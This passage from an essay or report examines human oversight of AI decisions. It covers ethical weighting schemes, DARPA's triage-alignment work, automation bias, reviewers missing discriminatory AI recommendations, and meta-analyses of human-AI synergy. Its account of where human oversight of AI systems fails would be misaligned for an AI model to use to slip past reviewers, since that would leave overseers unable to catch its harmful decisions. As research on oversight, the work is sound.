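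Other logicians have worked on choice under uncertainty, which the formula handles least well. *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) assigns a desirability to each way the world might be and uses these values to compute the expected value of each action, given what the agent knows. One of its examples is the miners' puzzle, which in its usual version has ten miners trapped together in one of two shafts as the water rises, and nobody knows which shaft they are in. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one drowns all ten, and blocking neither saves nine. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five on average. An agent that rated each option by its best outcome would gamble on a shaft, as the robot in scenario 3 appears to. The logic avoids this mistake, but people still have to supply the desirabilities.

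### Learning from many people's judgments

Designers can ask many people to judge whole cases, instead of asking one person for three weights, and have software work out what matters to them. WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019, did this for a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organizations compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, local poverty and other factors. Software then built a model of each participant's priorities. When a new donation arrived, every model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings using a voting rule that gives more points for a higher place.

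A city could prepare a rescue robot in a similar way. Residents, firefighters and doctors might compare pairs of imagined rescues, including some in which the robot disobeys an order. This would solve two problems with the ADC formula. Nobody would have to express their ethics as three numbers, and people would judge the cases themselves instead of relying on the AI's ratings. But they would still judge them in advance, and a majority could outvote the people the robot was most likely to harm.

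The philosopher John Harris objects to such methods in principle. He was criticizing the Moral Machine, a large online experiment that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in a fatal accident. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, quotes his reply that preferring to kill one person rather than another "doesn't make it moral", even if millions share the preference. Harris adds that reducing such decisions to a quiz removes the detail that makes them hard.

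Harris is right that a vote cannot make a prejudice acceptable. His objection is weaker against WeBuildAI, because the charity had to divide a limited supply of food, and the people affected have a reasonable claim to influence the choice. A designer could also combine voting with firm rules, so that participants decided only among options that respected everyone's basic rights.

### Matching a trusted medic

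DARPA's In the Moment program includes a person in another way, by trying to make an algorithm decide as that person would. DARPA (2022) launched it for fields where experts do not agree on a right answer, so developers have no agreed answer to train or test software against. Its main example is triage, deciding whom to treat first when there are more casualties than medics can handle.

Researchers first measure the attributes that shape a person's decisions, then build an algorithm that shares them. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes a score for how closely the algorithm aligns with the person, and a planned test of whether alignment makes people more willing to delegate. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) describes the aim as an AI that is both competent and aligned with expert decision-makers.

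*ALIGN* (2025) shows how this can work with a language model. It uses six attributes from a set of medical triage problems: following protocol, fairness, avoiding risk, continuing to care for the same patient, moral desert (what a person deserves), and doing the most good overall. *DecisionFlow* (2025) also uses six attributes and sets each one high or low, which gives 12 targets. In one problem from *ALIGN*, a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. An unaligned model treated the thief first. When the model's instructions called for high moral desert, it treated the other person first because he had more "moral merit".

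The example shows that a short instruction can change a model's ethical decisions, and why someone might not want it to. An algorithm that matches a medic will reproduce her vices as well as her virtues. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated, so medics may not consider who deserves treatment first. Medics can reasonably disagree about two equally urgent cases, but not about every choice that an attribute might influence.

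The published results are still limited. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that in the program's first phase the company's AI aligned with human decision-makers on several attributes, outperformed baseline models and earned higher ratings for trust. These are a contractor's claims about its own system. The second phase, which began in April 2025, aims to let people delegate high-stakes decisions with no human in the loop. According to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), this phase extends the work to cybersecurity, where a defender may have to choose between keeping data secret and keeping a system available. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), also part of the program, applies decision-maker alignment to choosing health insurance.

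*Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes October 2025 trials that tested delegation more directly, run by Dstl, the UK's defense research laboratory. Researchers first used desktop exercises and virtual reality to measure participants' priorities, such as whether they would treat an attacker before a victim, or favor a casualty from a similar military background when the injuries were comparable. Each participant then reviewed a lead medic's decisions and said whether she would delegate to that medic. The "medic" was an AI that either shared her priorities or did not. In March 2026 Dstl still described the analysis as future work.

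The researchers did not tell participants that the medic was an AI until the exercise was over. This kept people's feelings about AI from affecting the result, but the trials therefore measured willingness to delegate to what people took to be a colleague. Participants might hesitate if they knew it was software. Even a strong result would show only that people trust those who share their priorities, and as with the students in Nass and colleagues' experiment, that trust might not be deserved. For example, a medic who favors her own regiment might delegate to an AI that does the same, which would not help casualties from other regiments.

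In the Moment therefore includes people mainly as models for the machine to copy. If it succeeds, the person the algorithm resembles need not be present or even know about the decision. This could be very useful in a disaster with hundreds of casualties and two experienced medics, but it would also mean that no person had considered what should happen to many of the patients.

### Someone to bear the moral weight

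Susienka thinks something is lost in that case even if the decision is correct. Her argument concerns high-stakes decisions by people who already have duties to those affected, such as a judge sentencing a defendant or a doctor deciding on a patient's treatment. She uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect people are owed simply as moral agents. A judge shows this respect by seeing the defendant as a particular person and an equal, understanding what the sentence will do to his life, and taking responsibility for imposing it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. An AI system could recommend the same sentence, but it cannot take responsibility for it, and it lacks the human vulnerability that would let it grasp what prison means.

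She argues that delegation also harms the person who delegates. Judges who have to apply a law to real people keep asking whether the law is a good one. If they only pass on a machine's output, they lose that habit. Drawing on John Dewey, she extends this to citizens, who may stop feeling responsible for their society if software reads their preferences and acts for them.

One could object that Susienka simply assumes AI systems are not moral agents. She grants that many of them pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but sees no reason to expect that they will become capable of self-reflection or recognition. If they did, she would still ask whether people should hand their obligations to something that doesn't have the same relationships. A doctor owes something to a patient, much as Gilbert's walkers owe something to each other, and cannot fulfill that duty by finding someone cleverer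 to make the decision.

Her objection that AI judges people by statistics about others like them is less convincing. She says that probability reveals nothing about an individual case, but doctors rely on such statistics every day, and a patient deciding on surgery would be foolish to ignore the survival rate. Human institutions also often fail to give people the recognition she describes. For example, a clerk who rejects an insurance claim from a checklist may use less information about the claimant than an AI that has processed the whole file.

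The hardest objection is that if an AI made fewer mistakes than the doctor, insisting on a human decision would harm the health of some patients, many of whom would gladly give up the recognition. Susienka accepts that delegating to AI may sometimes be the best option, and that a person who has suffered from biased human judges may prefer a machine. She thinks the public should decide when people have a right to a human decision. Her standard also allows a compromise, since she condemns reporting an AI's conclusion without endorsing it as one's own. A doctor could consider the AI's recommendation in light of what she knows about the patient, and then make the decision herself.

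Requiring a human signature would not be enough. Susienka cites Karen Yeung's warning that people who oversee automated systems can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a machine they only partly control. She also doubts that they would often overrule it. Researchers can test whether people in this position catch a machine's unethical decisions.

Susienka's argument also applies to the ADC formula, because the person who chose the weights has never met the man under the debris and bears no moral burden for him in particular. But she sets aside decisions that must happen too fast for anyone to take control, and a rescue from a collapsing building may require one. Her case is much stronger in the hospital, where the care robot with two patients could call a nurse. Pflanzer and colleagues want people involved until machines can manage ethical decisions alone, whereas Susienka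 would want the nurse to come even if the robot always chose the right patient.

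## Whether people in the loop catch unethical decisions

When a care robot asks a nurse to approve a decision, her involvement helps patients only if she can recognize a bad choice and has the time and authority to stop it. Her judgment also has to be better than the robot's, because otherwise overruling it makes matters worse. And she has to feel that the decision is hers, or she has little reason to check it carefully. If any of these conditions is missing, her approval may be only a formality.

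Whether people catch unethical decisions also depends a lot on their role. Most experiments have studied people in the loop, who see each recommendation and can reject it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also describes people on the loop, who monitor a system and step in for exceptions, and people over the loop, who set its objectives and review its overall results. Whoever chooses the weights in *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming* is over the loop. EU lawmakers also rely on people who can reject a system's recommendations. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems will have to be able to override them and to stay aware of automation bias.

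### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own contrary evidence or judgment. It can lead a person to miss a problem the machine did not flag, or to follow advice she had the means to reject.

A randomized trial from 2025 suggests that training does not eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

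Physicians who received error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those who received the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large. But the comparison group had good advice on every case, so some of the gap may come from missing that help rather than from being misled. A third group working without AI would have separated these two effects. The trial also had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the training may have reduced the harm from flawed advice without eliminating it.

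Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

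People accept bad advice partly because checking it takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a favorable view of AI. People can also become less careful when the system is better. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés with algorithmic recommendations of varying quality. Those with the better algorithm put in less effort and judged the applicants less accurately. This is a serious problem for ethical oversight, because people overseeing a system that rarely does anything unethical have very little reason to keep checking it.

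Laboratory studies may exaggerate how often professionals defer to AI in their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In all four studies without it, experts did tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the other studies paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

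*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also reports a reassuring result. In its trial, software could barely distinguish the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, so the physicians had probably not copied its output. This is weaker evidence that they would have caught a mistake, because the notes would look the same whether a physician had rejected bad advice or ignored good advice.

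An unethical recommendation can also be harder to spot than a wrong diagnosis. A recruiter may find nothing odd in an AI's preference for one applicant over another, because the discrimination appears only across hundreds of choices. Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI models that favored candidates of a particular race. According to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), people without AI selected candidates from different groups at equal rates, but people with a biased AI chose the candidates it favored up to 90% of the time. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) adds that a moderately biased AI was enough to produce this effect. Unlike the trial in Pakistan, this experiment had a group without AI, and it shows that a biased AI led people to choose unfairly when they would have chosen fairly by themselves.

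### Overseeing an AI that is known to discriminate

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would resist a biased recommendation if warned about it. Their study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, involved 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Most of the researchers worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service.

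The researchers first recruited members of the public as applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants, with each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professional's pay depended on how well one of the chosen applicants had worked or how much that applicant had repaid.

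About a third of the professionals chose without AI help. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality to predict performance, and the rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that left both out. The generic AI strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers showed the professionals what their AI favored and told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, so those professionals did not have to discover the problem themselves.

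The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favored women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. But the AI still influenced them enough to reverse the direction of gender discrimination. People can evidently be too reluctant to take advice in general and still follow unfair advice too often.

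EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the study, suggests that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. Whether it does depends on the alternative. The generic AI strongly favored men and the professionals followed it only weakly, so oversight probably reduced the discrimination against women compared with letting the AI decide alone, though it didn't prevent it.

The professionals also had their own biases. Germans preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones, and these preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one. If a company lets staff overrule a fair AI, its hiring decisions may therefore still reflect some of the staff's prejudices.

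Interviews with 13 of the participants help explain why the warning had so little effect. They saw themselves as representatives of their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The experiment's payments gave them another reason to put fairness second. In the researchers' checks, the generic AI was about 91 to 92% accurate and the fair AI about 85%, so a professional who ignored gender and nationality gave up information that could earn her money. The sums were only a few euros, but an employee whose bonus depends on her results faces the same conflict.

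### When the machine gives moral advice

Discrimination in hiring can be measured, but when an AI advises on a moral dilemma, people may disagree about what counts as a mistake, and an overseer can rely only on her own judgment.

Many people say they would not defer to a machine on ethical questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, US military cadets worked for three months with an ethical advisor, either a humanoid robot or a person, and then faced a dilemma about whose lives to put at risk. Cadets with the robot often denied that it had any moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following its advice blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons.

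Distrusting an AI's moral advice may protect people less than they think. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI, but still tended to shift their judgments towards the AI's advice. An organization therefore can't learn how much an AI influences its staff by asking whether they trust its ethics.

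People may also not always be right to resist an AI's decisions. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's answers to moral dilemmas with those of the New York Times's ethics columnist. The 187 raters, who included scholars and clergy, found the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose. This does not show that GPT-4 reasoned as well as the columnist, because advice can seem useful and still be wrong. But GPT-4 is several generations old, and the person who checks an AI's decisions at a bank or hospital is rarely a professional ethicist.

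An overseer may also see the mistake and have a reason to leave it alone. In *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) report that people exploited a bot's faulty decisions instead of correcting them, and call the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea". For example, a loan officer whose pay depends on how much she lends might let the software approve people she knows cannot afford the repayments. Showing her the software's reasoning would not help, because she already knows what is wrong.

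### Less responsibility felt, more blame received

Schelble and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to AI and human advisors when making hard ethical decisions. People with an AI advisor reported less stress and felt less responsible than those with a human one, though they believed the AI performed worse. Lower stress might be welcome to a medic who makes dozens of such decisions in a night, but someone who feels less responsible also has less reason to question the advice. The results concern feelings and beliefs, so they don't establish that people with AI advisors made worse decisions.

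People who feel less responsible for a decision will probably still be blamed if it goes wrong. In the studies of a bank-lending team by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants held the human member more responsible for a mistake when the other member was an AI. A person could therefore take a decision less seriously because an AI advised it, and then be blamed more than if a colleague had advised it.

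The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", which Yeung later used for people in this position. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Official and public accounts of both concentrated on operators' errors, although the design of the system had made it hard for the operators to understand what was happening.

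In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. But her job was to sit through hours of uneventful driving and react within seconds if the car failed, and decades of research on automation had shown that people do this badly.

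Ben Green argues that governments create such positions by law. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, though most evidence suggests they cannot. He adds that these policies legitimize flawed algorithms. Suppose a welfare agency wants software to decide who loses their benefits. If the public objects, the agency can answer that a caseworker makes the final decision. The flawed software goes into use, and if someone wrongly loses her benefits, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker.

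Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could monitor and adjust its recommendations. But their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate.

Poland's former system for profiling unemployed people illustrates the problem of time and authority. Software sorted people into categories that determined what help they could get, and clerks could change the result. According to a 2019 AlgorithmWatch account, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Accurate software would also need few corrections, but the reasons given for the low rate included lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors.

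Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they adopt it. He does not want them to remove the caseworkers and let the software decide. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a commentary in The Parliament Magazine, makes a similar demand of the EU. In an experiment by the same researchers, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

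### Designs that improve oversight

The best evidence that people can make an algorithm's decisions fairer comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners there decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, with the help of a risk score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a technical fault had produced some incorrect scores. The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues (2022) then examined four years of decisions and found that, compared with the algorithm alone, the screeners reduced the disparity between Black and white children in how often a report led to an investigation from 20% to 9%. (The county never intended the algorithm to decide alone, so the 20% is hypothetical.)

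The screeners had the caller's account and could consider the whole case, while the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment saw only the information the AI had already used. The researchers limited the information deliberately, to make the comparison fair, but this left the professionals with little to add except their own preferences. In interviews, the professionals said that their value lay in judging an applicant's particular situation.

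Another approach is to have people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design and two others, in which people had to wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. The 199 participants were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. They were less likely to follow wrong suggestions with the three designs, taken together, than when they were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

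Recording a provisional answer before seeing the AI's may make people more stubborn without making them more discerning. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who did this were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. Such stubbornness would help in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, where people chose fairly without AI, but it would do little to correct a recruiter's preference for her own compatriots. Provisional answers also give the employer a record of what each person would have decided alone. If someone's first choices were fair and their final ones were not, the AI is the likely cause.

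An organization can also save people's attention for the cases that need it. Leibig and colleagues (2022) simulated a breast-screening service in which an AI handled the mammograms it was confident about, 63% of the total, and referred the rest to a radiologist. Compared with a radiologist reading every mammogram alone, this arrangement raised sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, by 2.6 percentage points and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, by 1.0 point.

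Selective escalation is harder to apply to ethics because it depends on the machine identifying difficult cases. An AI that discriminates against women may reject them with complete confidence. Designers would therefore also need fixed rules that always send certain decisions to a person. For example, a care robot might have to call the nurse whenever it is about to treat someone without consent, however confident it is that treatment is right.

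Smaller changes help too. Wilson and colleagues found that people who took a test of their unconscious racial associations before screening résumés could be 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) concludes from an experiment on parole decisions that explanations about fairness can make people's decisions fairer. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists relied on a language model more appropriately when it set out its reasoning step by step. When it listed possible diagnoses instead, they were at greater risk of following incorrect suggestions, even though radiologists are used to such lists.

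### When including people helps

A person is most likely to catch an unethical decision when she knows something relevant that the machine does not, forms her own view of the case, and can overrule the machine without being punished. The nurse is well placed to do this because she can examine both patients, talk to the one who is conscious, and overrule the robot without going beyond what a hospital expects of her. The recruiter who sees only the AI's grades and the data behind them is poorly placed to catch an unethical decision, however much she cares about fairness.

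Even a well-placed reviewer will miss discrimination that shows up only across many cases, so somebody has to examine decisions in bulk. That examination has to include the overrides, because Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment suggests that people can make a fair system's decisions unfair as well as correct an unfair system.

Organizations can also test whether their reviewers catch unethical decisions. A bank could mix some recommendations it knows are discriminatory in with the real ones, without letting them take effect, and count how many its loan officers reject. It should also count how many good recommendations they reject, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every unethical decision without telling good recommendations from bad ones. If the officers approve most of the discriminatory recommendations, asking them to be more careful is unlikely to be enough. The bank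 would have to change the software, or give the officers better information and more time, before it could reasonably hold them responsible for what they approve.

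## Whether people and AI together outperform the better of the two

A loan officer who checks her bank's software may make better decisions with it than she would without it, but worse decisions than the software would make alone. What the bank would do without her therefore determines whether her checking improves its decisions.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, distinguish augmentation from synergy. Augmentation means that a person with AI performs better than the person alone. Synergy means that the combination performs better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

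Augmentation is the right standard when the law or ethics requires a person to make the decision, since the only choice left is whether to give that person an AI. But Vaccaro and colleagues think most people who praise human-AI collaboration mean synergy, because without it the person or the AI alone would do at least as well.

### When a pair can beat its better member

Suppose a doctor and an AI each decide from X-rays whether a bone is broken. The AI is right 80% of the time and the doctor 70%. Their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether the doctor is right or wrong.

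The AI and the doctor are both right on 56% of the X-rays (0.8 × 0.7). Only the AI is right on 24% (0.8 × 0.3), only the doctor is right on 14% (0.2 × 0.7), and neither is right on the remaining 6%. There are only two possible answers, so when both are wrong they agree, and the doctor has no reason to look again. The pair can gain or lose only on the 38% of X-rays where they disagree and the doctor has to choose.

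Let *a* be the chance that she sides with the AI when only the AI is right, and *h* the chance that she keeps her own answer when only she is right. The pair's accuracy is then:

0.56 + 0.24a + 0.14h

The AI alone scores 0.80, which is 0.56 + 0.24, so the pair beats it only if:

0.24a + 0.14h > 0.24

This is the same as 0.14h > 0.24(1 − a). The left side is the share of X-rays on which she rightly overrules the AI, and the right side is the share on which she wrongly overrules it. She must therefore be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. Some ability to tell good advice from bad isn't enough. If *a* is 0.7 and *h* is 0.5, for example, the pair scores 79.8%, just below the 80% the AI scores alone.

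A doctor who cannot tell who is right, and follows the AI in a randomly chosen share *r* of their disagreements, can never meet the condition. In her case, *a* equals *r* and *h* equals 1 − *r*, so the pair's accuracy is 0.70 + 0.10*r*. This is a weighted average of the two members' scores, so it rises from 70% if she never follows the AI to a maximum of 80% if she always does.

The same doctor achieves augmentation at any rate above zero. If she settled every disagreement with the AI by tossing a coin, the pair would score 75%, five points more than she scores alone. Augmentation is therefore weak evidence that a person and an AI work well together, because a person can achieve it without being able to tell when the AI is wrong.

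For a doctor and an AI to do better together than the AI does alone, the doctor needs some sign of which cases she should decide. Her own confidence might be enough. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of X-rays and the doctor on 70%. She feels sure about half the X-rays and is right on 90% of those, and she is guessing on the other half, where she is right 50% of the time. If she keeps her answer when she is sure and takes the AI's when she is not, the pair is right 85% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8), assuming the AI does equally well on both halves.

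A better AI makes this much harder. The table compares the first AI with one that is right 95% of the time.

| Share of X-rays | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 66.5% |
| Only the AI right | 24% | 28.5% |
| Only the doctor right | 14% | 3.5% |
| Neither right | 6% | 1.5% |
| Best possible score for the pair | 94% | 98.5% |

The condition for synergy becomes 0.285a + 0.035h > 0.285. Even if the doctor never gives up a correct answer, so that *h* is 1, *a* must exceed about 0.88, compared with about 0.42 for the weaker AI. Her rule of trusting herself when she feels sure now gives the pair an accuracy of 92.5%, far better than her own 70% but worse than the AI alone. The rule would improve on the AI alone only if she were right more than 95% of the time when she felt sure.

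These figures hold only if the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent. If the doctor was wrong on every X-ray that the AI got wrong, she could never correct it. If they were never wrong on the same X-ray, a perfect choice at each disagreement would give the pair 100% accuracy. A partner who makes different mistakes can therefore help more than a more accurate one who makes the same mistakes.

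The calculation also counts every mistake equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that including people may be worthwhile even if they lower average accuracy, as long as they prevent rare but very harmful mistakes. A hospital might accept a few more false alarms to avoid missing a broken neck.

### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, each comparing the combination's performance with a baseline. The tasks included classifying images, spotting fake reviews and writing summaries.

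The researchers put these comparisons on a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative value means the combination did worse than the baseline.

| Effect sizes included | Number | Synergy (95% confidence interval) | Augmentation |
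|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) | 0.40 |

People working with AI did considerably better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. One of the researchers told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to do "quite a bit better".

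The result depended heavily on which partner was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who tested different tasks with the same interface and participant pool. The AI was 73% accurate on each task. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI scored 69%, less than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%, more than either alone.

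People would have scored the same 69% by following the AI in about 78% of their disagreements with it, chosen at random, so the result is no evidence that they could tell its good answers from its bad ones. The 90% is close to the 95% that people would have scored by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's, if their errors and the AI's were independent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

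The same pattern could also arise if people tend to stick with their own answers. Suppose that when a doctor and an AI disagree, she takes the AI's answer in half the cases where it is right and keeps her own in 80% of the cases where she is right. If she is right 70% of the time alone and the AI 80%, the pair is right 79.2% of the time, slightly less than the AI alone. If their accuracies are reversed, the pair is right 82.2% of the time, more than either alone. She is equally good at choosing between the answers in both cases, but her tendency to keep her own does less harm when she is the more accurate of the two.

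Results on decision tasks, where people chose from set options or gave a number, differed significantly from those on creation tasks, where they wrote or drew something, but the gain on creation tasks was not significantly different from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation suits collaboration because a person can supply the idea and an AI the routine parts. Or the AI of the time may have been bad at these tasks. On creation tasks, the combination beat the AI alone by an average of 1.07 and the person alone by only 0.52, which suggests that the person usually did better than the AI. That advantage may have since shrunk. *Has AI Surpassed Humans in Creative Idea Generation?*, a meta-analysis of 17 early studies of generative AI, found no significant overall difference between people's ideas and AI's.

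Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference to synergy. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation in synergy across the experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular use.

It is an even poorer guide to current AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the experiments predate frontier language models and mostly tested systems that sort cases into categories. The supplement to the preprint, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), reports average synergy of −0.59 with simpler "shallow" models, −0.02 with deep learning models, and −0.15 in "Wizard of Oz" setups, in which researchers only simulate an AI. The average was −0.56 for studies published in 2020 and 0.11 for those published in 2023, though neither the 2022 nor the 2023 average was distinguishable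 from zero.

This doesn't necessarily mean that people had learned to work with AI. The combination clearly beat the AI alone with deep learning models but tended to do worse than the AI with shallow models, so the experiments with deep learning may have had more tasks on which people outperformed the AI. The average loss of −0.23 is now best treated as a historical result. The condition for synergy still applies, but it becomes harder to meet as AI improves at tasks that people used to do better.

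### Generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their analysis for generative AI only, covering 420 papers with 1,955 effect sizes and almost no overlap with the earlier set. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

The first result rests on 451 experiments and the second on only 54, because most of the researchers did not measure how well the AI did alone. Without that measurement, an experimenter can show that a chatbot improved people's work, but not whether the chatbot would have done better without them. The 54 experiments may also differ from the rest in ways that affect the result. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outliers, the loss shrank to 0.20 but remained statistically significant.

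Combinations beat people alone by more when the AI was the stronger partner, as expected from the arithmetic. AI outperformed people mainly on decision tasks, while the two did about equally well on creation tasks. Synergy is easiest to achieve when the partners are equally good. If the doctor and the AI were both right 70% of the time, the condition would reduce to a + h > 1, which any ability to tell good answers from bad ones would satisfy.

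AI agents did nearly all the work of the review. They started from 1,759 records, followed citations to 15,495 more, judged which papers qualified and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages. Another agent, built on a model from a different company, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in another 30 papers. Most disagreements over full papers arose because the checking agent could not access the text. Vaccaro and colleagues call their own checks a sanity check and warn that different models may make the same errors.

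The review is the best evidence so far that the older pattern still holds with language models. It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, because it includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take a long time to publish, and the preprint does not break down the results by model. Newer models are probably stronger partners than the ones in many of these experiments. On a task that a person and an AI can each do from start to finish, stronger models should make augmentation larger, synergy harder to achieve, and measuring the AI alone more important.

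### Doctors with AI and AI without doctors

Medicine has produced a lot of evidence of augmentation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025. Most reported benefits from combining people with AI, especially in interpreting diagnostic tests. But the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured performance on a short task rather than what happened to patients.

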